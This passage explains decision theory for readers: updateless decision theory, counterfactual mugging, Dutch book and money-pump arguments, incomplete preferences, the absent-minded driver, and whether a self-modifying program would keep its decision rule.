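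A symmetrical version of the mugging removes the gamble. Whichever way the coin lands, Omega asks the agent for $10, then gives her $100 if she would also have paid had it landed the other way. An agent who would pay in both cases is certain to gain $90. An agent who would refuse in both, because she thinks it irrelevant what she would have done had the coin landed the other way, is certain to get nothing. So ignoring the possibilities that the coin has ruled out can leave an agent worse off however it lands. This doesn't show that the agent should pay in Nesov's problem, where paying leaves her worse off if the coin lands one way, and many people think she shouldn't.

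Another of Nesov's commenters invented No-mega, which asks for nothing and rewards people who would have refused to pay Omega. If the reward is $100 and p is the prior probability of meeting No-mega instead of Omega, then a policy of paying Omega is worth (1 − p) × $45 and a policy of refusing is worth p × $100. Paying is better only if p is less than 9/29, or about 0.31.

This calculation stays the same when Omega turns up. Suppose an agent began by thinking that No-mega was the likelier of the two. She then meets Omega and knows she will never meet No-mega. Under UDT she should still refuse to pay, because refusing would have won her No-mega's prize. A commenter objected that it was obviously wrong to use the old probabilities instead of the new ones. But a follower of UDT who pays Omega is already using the old probabilities, since under the new ones the coin has landed heads and there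 is no prize. In practice, an agent has little reason to expect either being, and for nearly any policy one can imagine a predictor that punishes it. The prior has to determine how much weight each predictor gets.

### Choosing an act and choosing a policy

Write F for the agent's decision function, x for her observation and E for expected value by her prior. The two versions of UDT are:

- UDT 1.0: on observing x, choose the act a with the highest E(U | F(x) = a).
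- UDT 1.1: find the policy f with the highest E(U | F = f), and on observing x, do f(x).

The first formula is EDT's with the observation removed from what the agent conditions on. The observation now only identifies which output she is choosing. "F(x) = a" means roughly "I do a when I see x". Demski and colleagues note that an agent can suppose this without contradiction as long as she doesn't already know the details of her own policy.

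In the mugging, both versions recommend paying. They differ when the agent has to coordinate with herself, as in an example from Demski and colleagues. An experimenter tells an agent that he will ask her twice to press a red button or a green one. She will get $10 if she presses green both times, $5 if she presses red both times, and otherwise nothing. After her first press, he erases her memory of the choice but not of the payoffs. He then tells her that this is the second time and asks again.

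She should obviously press green twice, but UDT 1.0 can recommend red. "This is the first time" and "this is the second time" are different observations, so the formula treats her responses to them as separate outputs and chooses one at a time. Let q be her credence that she presses green on the other occasion, and suppose that q is the same whichever button she considers now. Green is worth q × $10 and red is worth (1 − q) × $5, so red is better whenever q is below 1/3. If she starts with q below that threshold, she presses red both times and collects $5. This outcome matches her low credence in green, so it gives her no reason to revise it.

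Under UDT 1.1, she compares four policies. Two mix the colours and earn nothing, choosing red twice earns $5, and choosing green twice earns $10. She adopts green twice, and what she expects of herself on the other occasion no longer matters. UDT 1.0 would also recommend green if the experimenter did not tell her which occasion it was, because she would then have only one observation and one output to choose.

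The same fault can arise without amnesia. In an example from the *Updateless Decision Theory* entry, someone tosses a coin, shows the agent the result and offers her $10 or $20. He also simulates what she would have chosen if the coin had landed the other way, and gives her nothing if the two choices differ. UDT 1.0 can recommend the $10, again if she thinks there is less than a one-in-three chance that she would have chosen the $20 after the other result.

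Dai found the problem in 2010 with a case in which the two choices have to differ. Omega copies an agent, numbers the copies 1 and 2, and asks each to pick A or B. Each gets $10 if they pick different letters. Copy 1 considers what her picking A implies about copy 2. If it implies that copy 2 also picks A, then by symmetry picking B implies that copy 2 picks B, and she cannot win. If it implies that copy 2 picks B, then either letter wins, so she may as well pick A. But copy 2 can reason the same way and also pick A. Under UDT 1.1, both copies compare whole policies and find two that win: "A if numbered 1, B if numbered 2" and the reverse. They run the same program, so they break the tie the same way and both win. This remedy relies on the copies being identical, and it is less clear what to do when the other party runs a different program.

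McAllister points out that once an agent has found the best policy and remembers it, she never needs to calculate an expected utility again. But finding that policy can mean comparing a huge number of policies. Ten yes-or-no signals can combine in 1,024 ways, so an agent with two available acts in each case has 2 to the power of 1,024 policies, a number with 309 digits. Demski and colleagues say it is not feasible to build a powerful agent that settles everything in one computation like this. They therefore focus mostly on UDT 1.0 when they ask whether an agent would keep its own decision rule, and they assume that the coordination problems do not arise.

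### Where functional decision theory fits

FDT belongs with UDT on the question of updating. In its formula, too, the observation only identifies the output in question.

| Theory | Quantity to maximise | Conditions on x? | Pay after heads? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EDT | E(U given x, act = a) | Yes | No |
| CDT | E(U given x, do(act = a)) | Yes | No |
| Timeless decision theory | E(U given x, do(F(x) = a)) | Yes | No |
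| FDT | E(U given do(F(x) = a)) | No | Yes |
| UDT 1.0 | E(U given F(x) = a) | No | Yes |
| UDT 1.1 | E(U given F = f) | No | Yes |

Treating a choice as the output of a computation is not enough to make an agent pay. An agent who follows timeless decision theory, Yudkowsky's predecessor to FDT, knows that Omega's prediction depends on the same computation as her act. She still refuses, because she has already conditioned on heads, and given heads the prediction earns her nothing.

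A follower of FDT uses the "do" operator to intervene on the output in her graph, while a follower of UDT 1.0 conditions on the output as if it were evidence. The *Updateless Decision Theory* entry quotes Soares as saying that Dai does not endorse FDT's use of graphs. As Soares recalls, Dai hopes that the right suppositions will follow from ordinary conditioning once there is a good way to assign probabilities to logical facts. FDT's followers still need a method for drawing the graph, and UDT's still need a suitable prior over what their own programs will do.

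### When updating makes no difference

Choosing by the prior usually leads to the same act as updating first, as with the umbrella and the grey sky. One can work out exactly when UDT 1.0 selects the same act as a theory that updates.

List the observations the agent might make, so that exactly one of them will occur, and call each one a branch. Her prior expectation for doing a in response to x is an average over the branches o:

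E(U | F(x) = a) = Σ P(o | F(x) = a) × E(U | o, F(x) = a)

Suppose now that two things hold:

- Her choice of a does not change the probability of any branch.
- Her choice of a does not change the expected payoff in any branch other than x.

Every term in the sum is then constant except the one for x, and the formula becomes

E(U | F(x) = a) = P(x) × E(U | x, F(x) = a) + a constant.

P(x) is the same for every act, so the act that maximises the left side also maximises E(U | x, F(x) = a). For someone who has observed x, doing a is equivalent to having a decision function that outputs a on x. A follower of EDT therefore maximises the same quantity, and the two theories agree. Dai had described the same thing in terms of programs, saying that an agent can disregard any possible world that never runs her algorithm on her present input and doesn't otherwise depend on the output.

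The mugging violates the second condition, because what the agent does on heads changes her payoff on tails. Transparent Newcomb violates the first. An agent who finds the large box empty gets $1,000 in any case, but her chance of finding it full falls from 99% to 1% if she would take both boxes. XOR blackmail and Parfit's hitchhiker also violate the first condition, because the agent's response affects whether the letter comes in XOR blackmail and whether she reaches the city in Parfit's hitchhiker.

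Demski and colleagues require only that these effects be negligible, but how small they must be depends on the stakes. Suppose that someone who would leave the $1,000 in transparent Newcomb has an even chance of finding the large box full. UDT recommends leaving the $1,000 if being a two-boxer would lower that chance by more than 0.05 percentage points. With a million dollars in one branch and a thousand in the other, the two theories recommend different choices even when the predictor can hardly tell one-boxers from two-boxers.

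### A coin of unknown bias

Demski and colleagues devised a variant of the mugging in which an agent should sometimes update on one piece of information and not on another. Omega now uses a biased coin, with every bias from "never heads" to "always heads" equally likely. Omega first shows the agent some demonstration tosses. The official toss then lands heads, and Omega asks for $10. Whether the agent should pay depends on how Omega decides whether to give the $100 on tails.

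In version A, Omega considers what she would have done on heads after seeing the same demonstration tosses. Let h be the probability of heads on the official toss, given those tosses. If she is someone who pays after such a demonstration, she loses $10 with probability h and gains $100 with probability 1 − h. Paying is the better policy when

(1 − h) × $100 > h × $10,

which is to say when h is below 10/11. With all biases equally likely at first, a run of n heads and no tails makes the probability of another head (n + 1)/(n + 2). After nine heads in a row h is exactly 10/11, and paying and refusing are equally good. After ten it is 11/12, and she should keep her money.

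In version B, Omega ignores which demonstration she actually saw. It adds up the probability that she would pay over all the demonstrations she might have seen, and gives her the $100 on tails with that probability. Omega asks for money only on heads, so take this to be the chance that she pays given that the official toss lands heads. Let w be the probability, again given heads, of one particular run of demonstration tosses. Before any tosses, heads and tails are equally likely overall. Deciding to pay after that run therefore adds

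1/2 × w × $100 − 1/2 × w × $10 = w × $45

to her prior expectation. This is positive for every run, so she should always pay. After a demonstration of ten heads in a row she still hands over the $10, although that demonstration made heads eleven times as likely as tails on the official toss.

The difference follows from the two conditions for agreement. In version A, what she would do after ten heads has no effect on her winnings after any other run, so UDT and updating on the demonstration lead to the same choice. In version B, her response to each run affects her winnings after all the others. She doesn't update on the official toss in either version, because Omega doesn't. Demski and colleagues conclude that an agent should update on a piece of information exactly when Omega does so in reasoning about her. They want a similar result for facts that an agent learns by calculation, where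 her earliest probabilities may be close to arbitrary.

### Which observer one is

In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Dai says that anthropic reasoning, not muggings, first led him toward UDT. Anthropic reasoning concerns what to conclude from one's own existence and position, especially when several observers have the same evidence. In the discussion under *List of Problems That Motivated UDT* (2012), he says he was writing about it in 1997, before he had any interest in AI, because he wondered how people would handle probabilities once someone could copy minds. The first problem on his list is Sleeping Beauty. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. When she wakes, how confident should she be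 that the coin landed heads? Some philosophers say 1/2, because she has learned nothing new, and others say 1/3, because over many repetitions a third of her wakings follow heads.

A follower of UDT can act without an answer. According to *Another attempt to explain UDT* (2010), she can behave as if there were no fact about which day it is, and choose for all her wakings at once. Suppose that at each waking she can take a bet that loses $3 on heads and wins $2 on tails. Under the prior, taking it is worth 1/2 × (−$3) + 1/2 × $4 = $0.50, because she wins twice on tails. So she accepts, as would someone with a credence of 1/3 in heads. If the experimenters settle only one of the two bets on tails, taking it is worth −$0.50, and she refuses, as would someone with a credence of 1/2. Now suppose that on tails the experimenters create two copies of her, and each copy wins $2. The right choice then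 depends on whether she cares about her copies' total or average winnings, so the dispute about which observer she is likely to be becomes a question about what she values.

Dai's first version of UDT went further by giving an agent preferences about how a whole collection of possible worlds turns out. If what she wants in one world doesn't depend on what happens in another, her preferences can take the form of a utility function and a probability for each world. On this view, a prior partly reflects how much she cares about each world, and it makes sense even if all the worlds exist.

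UDT specifies which bets Beauty should take but not how surprised she should be to learn that the coin landed heads, so someone who wanted to know what to expect on waking may feel that their question is unanswered. UDT also doesn't accommodate a preference that only *this* copy should prosper, a limit Dai conceded when he discussed the Bomb case.

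## Consistency requirements and the arguments for them

An agent who updates can end up wishing she had bound her later self, and defenders of updateless choice treat this as a kind of inconsistency. Decision theorists ask for consistency in at least four ways, and an argument for one is not an argument for the others:

- At any one time, an agent's credences obey the probability axioms.
- When she learns something, she changes her credences by conditioning on it.
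- Her preferences obey the axioms of expected utility.
- She later carries out the plan she judged best earlier, provided her basic preferences have not changed. This is dynamic consistency.

Parfit's hitchhiker can meet the first three requirements and still violate the fourth by keeping her $1,000 once she reaches the city. The usual argument for each requirement is that someone who violates it would accept a series of trades that leaves her worse off whatever happens.

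### Coherent credences

Credences obey the probability axioms if they lie between 0 and 1, truths that are certain get 1, and the credence in "A or B" is the sum of the credences in A and B whenever A and B cannot both be true. An agent's credences in A and not-A must therefore add up to 1.

In 1946, the physicist Richard Cox gave an argument for this that does not mention betting. It has four main premises:

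1. A degree of belief in a claim, given some evidence, is a single real number.
2. The degree of belief in not-A depends only on the degree of belief in A.
3. The degree of belief in "A and B" depends only on the degree of belief in B and the degree of belief in A given B.
4. Logically equivalent claims get the same number, however the agent arrives at it.

A reasoner can work out her degree of belief in "A and B and C" by combining A with B first or B with C first, and both routes must give the same answer. Cox showed that, with some assumptions about smoothness, this requirement means her degrees of belief can be rescaled so that the rule for "and" is multiplication and the rule for "not" is subtraction from 1. In *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)*, Wyeth sums up the premises as requiring that beliefs about related things "pull on each other".

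Someone who thinks evidence can be too vague to support an exact number will reject the first premise. The conclusion also depends on the smoothness assumptions, and Joseph Halpern showed in 1999 that it can fail when the agent has opinions about only finitely many claims.

Cox's result also does not fix the numerical scale for credences. An agent with a credence of 0.6 in both A and not-A can satisfy his premises if she uses 0.6 to mean "as likely as not". We cannot fault her without knowing how she acts on that number.

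Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti supplied the link to action in the 1920s and 1930s. Suppose the agent will pay $0.60 for a bet that returns $1 if A is true, and $0.60 for a bet that returns $1 if A is false. A bookmaker sells her both for $1.20. Exactly one of them pays out, so she loses $0.20 whatever happens. If her credences were 0.4 and 0.4, he would buy the two bets from her for $0.80 and collect $1. Such a set of bets is a Dutch book, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives a recipe for constructing one against every violation of the axioms. The argument for coherent credences is then:

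1. If an agent's credence in a claim is q, she should be willing to buy or sell a $1 bet on it for $q.
2. If her credences violate the axioms, some set of bets at these prices loses her money whatever happens.
3. If her credences obey the axioms, no finite set of bets at these prices does so.
4. It is irrational to be open to a sure loss that one could have avoided.
5. So her credences should obey the axioms.

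Steps 2 and 3 are theorems, while steps 1 and 4 are assumptions. One objection to step 1 is that an agent can refuse to bet. Another is that she may find each of two bets acceptable but not both together. For example, someone with $4 who needs $2 for the bus might risk $2 on either bet but not $4 on both. Measuring the bets in utility instead of money helps only if the utility of two bets together equals the sum of their separate utilities.

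One objection to step 4 is that the agent might meet a bookmaker whose trades benefit her. If he bought both bets from her at $0.60 each, she would make a sure gain of $0.20. The philosopher Alan Hájek answers that agents should accept favourable bets as well as fair ones. An agent with coherent credences of 0.5 and 0.5 would then also sell both bets at $0.60 each and make the same $0.20, so a sure gain does not require incoherence.

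Many philosophers now treat the loss as a symptom of inconsistency in how the agent values the bets. Together the two bets return exactly $1, but she values them at $1.20 when she considers them one at a time. Ramsey thought it absurd for a choice to depend on how the options are described. On this interpretation, her valuations are faulty even if she never meets a bookmaker. But the interpretation still assumes that her credences determine what she thinks bets are worth, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds little reason to think that rationality demands this.

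The requirement is also strict about mathematics. Someone who has not heard that Fermat's Last Theorem has been proved may reasonably be less than certain of it, yet a bookmaker can sell her a bet against it that is sure to lose. An agent uncertain about the output of her own decision function is in the same position. If the axioms demand certainty about every logical truth, her credences violate them, but she may be responding sensibly to what she has worked out so far.

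### Updating by conditioning

David Lewis devised a Dutch book against people who plan to update other than by conditionalization, and Paul Teller published it in 1973. For example, an agent will draw two balls, without replacement, from an urn of five red balls and five white ones. Before the first draw, her credence is 1/2 that the first ball will be red, and 5/9 that the second will be white if the first is red. She plans to ignore the first draw, so after a red ball her credence that the second will be white will still be 1/2.

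The bookmaker first sells her three bets at prices she thinks fair:

| Bet | Price | Returns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First ball red and second ball white | $5.00 | $18 |
| First ball white | $5.00 | $10 |
| First ball red | $0.50 | $1 |

She has paid $10.50. If the first ball is white, she gets back $10 and loses $0.50. If it is red, she gets back $1, and the bookmaker then offers to buy from her a bet that returns $18 if the second ball is white. Her credence is 1/2, so she thinks $9 is a fair price and sells. If the second ball is white, her first bet returns the $18 she owes him, and otherwise neither of those bets pays anything. Either way she has received $10 in all, so she again loses $0.50.

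This example does not count against UDT, because the best policy, judged by the prior, is to bet as though one had conditioned. A follower of UDT would ask at least $10 for the last bet. An agent takes the loss if she treats her old, unconditional credence in a white ball as her new credence.

The argument assumes that she has a definite plan for changing her credences and that the bookmaker knows it. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen pointed out that if she has no such plan, the bookmaker has no strategy that is sure to work. The result is therefore an argument against planning to update by a rival rule, but not against every departure from conditioning. Gallow notes in an abstract on PhilArchive that the theorems also assume, roughly, that no two things the agent might learn can both be true. In the urn example, she learns either that the first ball is red or that it is white.

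The same method appears to prove too much, because it also supports a principle called Reflection, which it is sometimes sensible to violate. Reflection requires an agent's present credence in a claim, supposing that she will later have credence r in it, to be r. Anyone who violates it is open to a similar series of bets. William Talbott imagines someone who had spaghetti last night and eats it about one night in ten. She expects that in a year she will have forgotten the meal and will have a credence of 0.1 that she ate spaghetti that night. That is no reason to doubt it now. David Christensen imagines someone who has taken a drug that will soon convince him he can fly. He should not think he will be able to fly just because he expects to believe it.

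Christopher Hitchcock therefore proposed that a Dutch book reveals irrationality only when the bookmaker knows nothing that the agent does not. This handles the spaghetti case, because the bookmaker can place the last bet only by remembering what the agent has forgotten. It doesn't handle the drug case, because the drug leaves memory intact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also objects that whether someone's beliefs are inconsistent does not depend on what anybody else knows.

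Hitchcock applied his test to Sleeping Beauty. Suppose Beauty will have a credence of 1/2 in heads whenever she wakes. On Sunday, she takes a bet that wins $15 on tails and loses $15 on heads. At each waking, she takes a bet that wins $10 on heads and loses $10 on tails. She thinks every bet is fair, but she loses $5 either way, because she loses $15 and wins $10 if the coin lands heads, and wins $15 and loses $10 twice if it lands tails. A bookmaker who sleeps and wakes with her can offer these bets without knowing which day it is. Hitchcock took this to favour a credence of 1/3 in heads.

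Critics reply that the second waking bet occurs only when it is sure to lose, so the loss comes from the set-up as well as from Beauty's beliefs. Beauty could also keep her credence of 1/2 and refuse the waking bets, because a policy of accepting them loses $5 on average by her prior.

### Preferences and money pumps

Coherent credences do not make someone an expected-utility maximiser, because she also needs suitable preferences. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences over lotteries fit some utility function if and only if they satisfy four axioms:

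- Completeness: for any two lotteries, she prefers one to the other or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if she likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, she likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: if she prefers X to Y, she also prefers a chance of X to the same chance of Y when both come with the same alternative Z.
- Continuity: if she prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some mixture of X and Z is better than Y and some other mixture is worse.

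Money pumps are meant to show that agents ought to satisfy the axioms, which the theorem itself does not show. Suppose that an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. She starts with C, pays a cent to swap it for B, another to swap B for A, and a third to swap A for C. She ends up with C again, three cents poorer. She could avoid this by refusing one of the trades once she saw where they were leading, but her preferences would still be cyclic. *Money Pumps, Synchronic and Diachronic* (Levy 2014) argues that a newer version of the pump, which does not spread the trades over time, faces the same kind of objection.

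There is a similar money pump for agents who violate independence. An agent prefers X to Y, but she prefers a coin toss between Y and Z to one between X and Z. She holds a ticket that gives her X on heads and Z on tails. She pays $1 to replace X with Y. If the coin lands tails, she has Z and is $1 poorer. If it lands heads, she pays another $1 to exchange Y for X, and is $2 poorer than if she had kept her original ticket. The pump works only if, after heads, she ignores what would have happened on tails. An agent who sticks to the policy she chose before the toss keeps Y after heads, so she pays only once, for a gamble she preferred. This argument for independence therefore assumes that agents should ignore outcomes that didn't occur, which followers of UDT deny.

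Completeness is the most disputed of the four axioms. *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) cites a common defence, that "people, in the end, make choices", and lists Leonard Savage and Robert Aumann among those who do not think rationality requires completeness. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley explains why having to choose does not make someone's preferences complete. Suppose someone has no preference between a Fabergé egg and her lost wedding album. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer the egg. If she still has no preference after the dollar is added, she has what he calls a preferential gap. She might pick one at random, but that would not show that she values them equally.

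The money pump for completeness uses such a gap. Let A be the egg with a dollar, A− the egg alone, and B the album. The agent prefers A to A− but has no preference between B and either of them. She starts with A, swaps it for B, and then swaps B for A−. She ends up with the egg but not the dollar, even though she knew in advance which trades she would be offered.

Thornley replies that her preferences don't force her to accept both trades. She can follow a policy of never choosing an option she likes less than one she has already turned down, so after giving up A she would keep B. He argues that this policy never requires her to act against her preferences, provided her strict preferences are transitive and she can foresee the trades. The policy would conflict with her preferences only if B were worse than A and her only other option were worse still. Both options would then be worse than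 A, so she would not have given up A.

Completeness also matters for the other axioms, because Johan Gustafsson assumes it when he argues for transitivity, independence and continuity in his book defending expected utility. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), many decision theorists accept a weaker requirement, that the missing preferences can be filled in without contradiction.

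John Wentworth and David Lorell defend completeness in *Why Not Subagents?*, claiming that an agent with incomplete preferences can always do better by committing to fill the gaps. Suppose an agent prefers pepperoni pizza to mushroom but cannot rank anchovy against either. If it has mushroom, it might refuse to swap it for anchovy, even though it could later swap the anchovy for pepperoni. Thornley replies in the piece's discussion that an agent who foresees the second swap can make the first without any commitment. Wentworth responds that real agents rarely know which trades they will be offered.

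Thornley then extends his rule to uncertain offers. Suppose the second swap has an even chance of being available, and the agent would take it with probability p. Swapping mushroom for anchovy then amounts to a lottery that gives pepperoni with probability p/2 and anchovy otherwise. The agent chooses the lottery or the mushroom, whichever it prefers, and if it has no preference, neither choice is a mistake. The agent no longer needs to be certain about the trades, but it still needs a model of them. A designer who had to set the preferences of a short-sighted agent might have reason to fill the gaps in them. Even then, Thornley shows that filling the gaps need not reduce the risk of a bad series of trades if the various series are equally likely.

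Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* turns Thornley's policy into a formal rule. At each step, the agent considers the plans it finds acceptable and chooses one that none of the others beat at an earlier step. Petersen proves that an agent following this rule does not end up with an outcome worse than another it could have had, even under some kinds of uncertainty. A commenter on Thornley's policy had worried that the agent's past choices would gradually complete its preferences. Petersen distinguishes what an agent may choose from what it does choose. For example, if a mule that cannot rank hay against water sets off towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it was free to choose the water at the start.

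Incomplete preferences may still cause other problems. In *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity*, Doody argues that any plausible theory on which agents with incomplete preferences should not disprefer an option that never does worse than its rival violates transitivity, which exposes them to money pumps. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) shows that such preferences can make independence conflict with another attractive axiom, that someone who prefers one lottery to another must prefer at least one possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. So Thornley and Petersen have a good answer to the money pump for completeness, but an agent with incomplete preferences may have to give up some other principle.

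### Carrying out a plan

The argument for dynamic consistency also appeals to avoidable loss. Suppose that on Monday an agent judges one plan best but foresees that she will abandon it on Tuesday, even though her goals won't change. She would pay on Monday to bind herself to the plan. Someone who would carry it out anyway would get the same result without paying. So by her own standards on Monday, the agent wastes money because she would otherwise abandon her plan.

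This assumes that an agent should act on Tuesday according to her judgement on Monday, which causal decision theorists dispute. In counterfactual mugging, an agent would pay before Omega scans her to bind herself to comply, but once the coin has landed heads, refusing saves her $10.

Philosophers distinguish three ways of dealing with foreseen changes of mind. A naive chooser picks the plan that looks best now and reconsiders at every step. A sophisticated chooser predicts what she will do later and picks the best plan that she will actually carry out. A resolute chooser picks the best plan and follows it even when she would rather not. In Parfit's hitchhiker problem, a sophisticated chooser never breaks her plans, but she dies in the desert because she knows she would not pay once rescued and so cannot plan to pay. A resolute chooser promises to pay and does so after she is rescued. Petersen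 remarks that AI alignment researchers often discuss an informal version of resoluteness, which they call updatelessness.

If an expected-utility maximiser conditions on what she learns, forgets nothing and faces no predictor, all three ways of choosing lead to the same acts.

### Selling empty boxes to a causal decision theorist

Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer use a predictor to construct a betting argument in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (2021). A seller offers two closed boxes at $1 each. The buyer may take one of them or neither, but not both. The day before, the seller predicted his choice and put $3 in each box that she expected him not to buy. They both believe that her prediction is right with probability 0.75. If he follows CDT, he reasons like this:

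1. She predicted at most one purchase, so his credences that she expected him to buy the first box and that she expected him to buy the second add up to at most 1.
2. At least one of these credences is therefore 1/2 or less.
3. That box has at least an even chance of holding $3, so it is worth at least $1.50.
4. It costs $1, so buying it gains him at least $0.50.

He buys a box for $1, but there is a 0.75 probability that the seller has foreseen this and left it empty. On average, he gets back 0.25 × $3 = $0.75, so he loses $0.25. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) describes such a game as creating a "causal delusion" about its expected value. EDT and FDT both recommend buying nothing.

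The second version turns the buyer's average loss into a certain one, which makes it a Dutch book. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she offers to cancel the sale for $0.20, and the buyer has no way to bind himself to refuse the boxes. He knows that on Tuesday he will buy one of them, and that it will probably be empty. Under CDT, he should therefore pay $0.20 on Monday to avoid an expected loss of $0.25. He then loses $0.20, although he could have kept all his money by refusing both offers.

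In Death in Damascus, causal decision theorists reply that the man is in trouble wherever he goes. They cannot say the same of the buyer, who can walk away from the boxes. They can still object that the seller knows which boxes are empty, and that it is no disgrace to lose to someone with inside knowledge. This objection has some force in the first version, but the buyer knows how good the seller's information is and can still decline. In the second version, the seller makes the same offer on Monday whatever she put in the boxes, so her inside knowledge gives her no further advantage.

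A causal decision theorist might also deny that a rational buyer is so predictable. If the buyer chose between the boxes by tossing a coin that the seller could not predict, he would have at least an even chance of getting $3 and make money on average. But Oesterheld and Conitzer stipulate that she predicts well, and under CDT he has no reason to prefer the coin, just as the man in Damascus had no reason to buy one.

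The best reply is that he decides correctly on both days. On Monday, he expects Tuesday's purchase to lose him money, and he can prevent it. On Tuesday, he can only affect whether he takes a box and which one, not what is in it. He pays $0.20 because he cannot control his later self, much as someone might pay to keep cigarettes out of the house, although the comparison is imperfect because he wants money on both days. If so, the example shows that CDT is dynamically inconsistent, which many causal decision theorists already accept, but not whether that is a fault.

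### The absent-minded driver

Forgetfulness creates a conflict between plan and choice even when nobody predicts the agent's choice. In *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) describe a man planning his drive home from a bar. If he leaves the motorway at the first exit, he ends up in a disastrous area (payoff 0); if he leaves at the second, he gets home (payoff 4); and if he passes both, he spends the night in a motel (payoff 1). The exits look alike, and when he reaches one he cannot remember whether he has already passed another.

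Suppose first that the driver must either always leave or always continue. Leaving gives 0 and continuing gives 1, so he plans to continue. When he reaches an exit, he reasons that under this plan he is equally likely to be at either one. Leaving now seems to be worth 1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × 4 = 2, so he wants to change his plan. But if he is a driver who always leaves, he must be at the first exit, so he should continue after all.

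Chance lets him do better. If he continues with probability p at each exit, his plan is worth

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

This is highest when p = 2/3, where it is 4/3. The conflict remains, however. Let α be his credence, on reaching an exit, that it is the first. If he assumes that whatever probability he adopts now will also apply at any later exit, the expected payoff is

α(4p − 3p²) + (1 − α)(4 − 3p).

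The best p is then (7α − 3)/(6α), or 0 if that is negative. It equals 2/3 only if α = 1, meaning he is sure he has not passed an exit. That would be an odd belief, because under his plan he always reaches the first exit and reaches the second two times in three, so over many trips three fifths of his arrivals are at the first. If he sets α to that fraction, 0.6, the best p is 1/3.

Piccione and Rubinstein also describe another way of assigning credence. The driver can first assign a probability to each whole journey, then divide it equally among the exits he reaches on that journey. One journey in three ends at the first exit, and the other two reach both, so α is 1/3 + 1/2 × 2/3 = 2/3. The first method resembles the answer 1/3 in Sleeping Beauty, and the second resembles the answer 1/2.

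He could instead suppose that he controls only his choice at the present exit, and that he will continue with probability 2/3 at any other exit. With α = 0.6, leaving is worth 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. Continuing is worth 2 on average if he is at the first exit and 1 if he is at the second, so it is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6. Since the two options are worth the same, he has no reason to depart from his plan.

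| Credence that this is the first exit | His choice applies at both exits | His choice applies only here |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Continue with probability 2/3 | Continue |
| 0.6 | Continue with probability 1/3 | Any probability is equally good |
| 2/3 | Continue with probability 5/12 | Continue |

His plan remains acceptable in only two of these six cells. So whether he faces a conflict depends on his credence about where he is and on what he thinks he is choosing. In *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Aumann, Hart and Perry conclude that planning and acting involve different considerations but no inconsistency. In *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, Gilboa argues that we should describe such problems so that no decision point occurs twice on the same journey, which makes the paradox disappear. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that the best plan always remains acceptable if the driver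 counts arrivals and treats his other choices as fixed, but they do not think this reasoning is always right. A follower of UDT does not need α, because she chooses p = 2/3 using her prior and acts on it at every exit.

If the driver counts arrivals and assumes that his choice applies at both exits, the only plan he has no reason to change is to continue with probability 4/9. Its expected payoff is 32/27, or about 1.19. The best plan has an expected payoff of 4/3, so a driver can have no reason to change his plan at either exit and still do worse than he could have.

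### More than one way to be consistent

The other requirements can also be met in more than one way. The agent with credences of 0.6 in A and 0.6 in not-A can avoid the Dutch book by changing them to 0.6 and 0.4, 0.5 and 0.5, or 0.01 and 0.99. The bookmaker's profit shows that something is wrong, but not which number to change. The agent with the urn could decide to condition, or keep her plan and change her initial credences to fit it. Someone with circular preferences among A, B and C can reverse any one of the three. The buyer could become dynamically consistent by refusing the boxes on Tuesday, as he hoped to on Monday, or by coming to think on Monday that buying one is a good idea.

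Wyeth complains that Bayesian theory, which demands coherent credences and conditioning, gives people no method for repairing their inconsistencies. It also doesn't specify which prior to start from, and he points out that priors that fail to capture anything about reality are simply mistaken beliefs. According to the Complete Class Theorem, as Thornley states it, a policy avoids being worse than another in some circumstances and better in none if and only if it maximises expected utility by some prior that gives every possible circumstance a positive probability. The theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive, but any such prior will do. An agent who is almost certain that she will meet No-mega, which rewards people for refusing Omega, can satisfy all four requirements by refusing to pay, and one who is almost certain that she will meet Omega can satisfy them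 by paying.

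## Whether an agent would keep its own decision rule

An agent with coherent credences and preferences may still wish she made decisions differently. She is reflectively consistent if, on examining her decision rule, she does not prefer to replace it. People can rarely replace theirs at will, so most work on this requirement concerns programs that can edit their own code.

Dynamic consistency concerns an agent's plans and acts, while reflective consistency concerns the rule that produces them. The two often fail together, because a program that expects to abandon today's best plan has a reason to change its rule today. But a program that never abandons a plan can still have a reason to change its rule. In the example with the red and green buttons, a program following UDT 1.0 may press red twice and collect $5. It uses the same prior both times and never abandons a plan. Yet if it could rewrite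 itself beforehand to press green twice, it would, and it would collect $10.

### Rewriting before and after the prediction

Suppose that a program follows CDT and cares only about money. On Monday it can edit its own code, on Tuesday a predictor reads the code and fills Newcomb's boxes, and on Wednesday the program chooses. The predictor is right 99% of the time. On Monday, the program reasons as follows:

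1. The predictor will read whatever code exists on Tuesday, so an edit today will affect the prediction.
2. Without an edit, the program will take both boxes on Wednesday. The opaque box then has a 1% chance of being full, and the expected payoff is $11,000.
3. With an edit that makes it take one box, the opaque box has a 99% chance of being full, and the expected payoff is $990,000.
4. The edit is therefore worth $979,000, and CDT recommends it.

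Once the predictor has filled the boxes, the program cannot change their contents by editing its decision rule, and the edit would only cost it $1,000. If it did not make the edit on Monday, it keeps CDT and takes both boxes.

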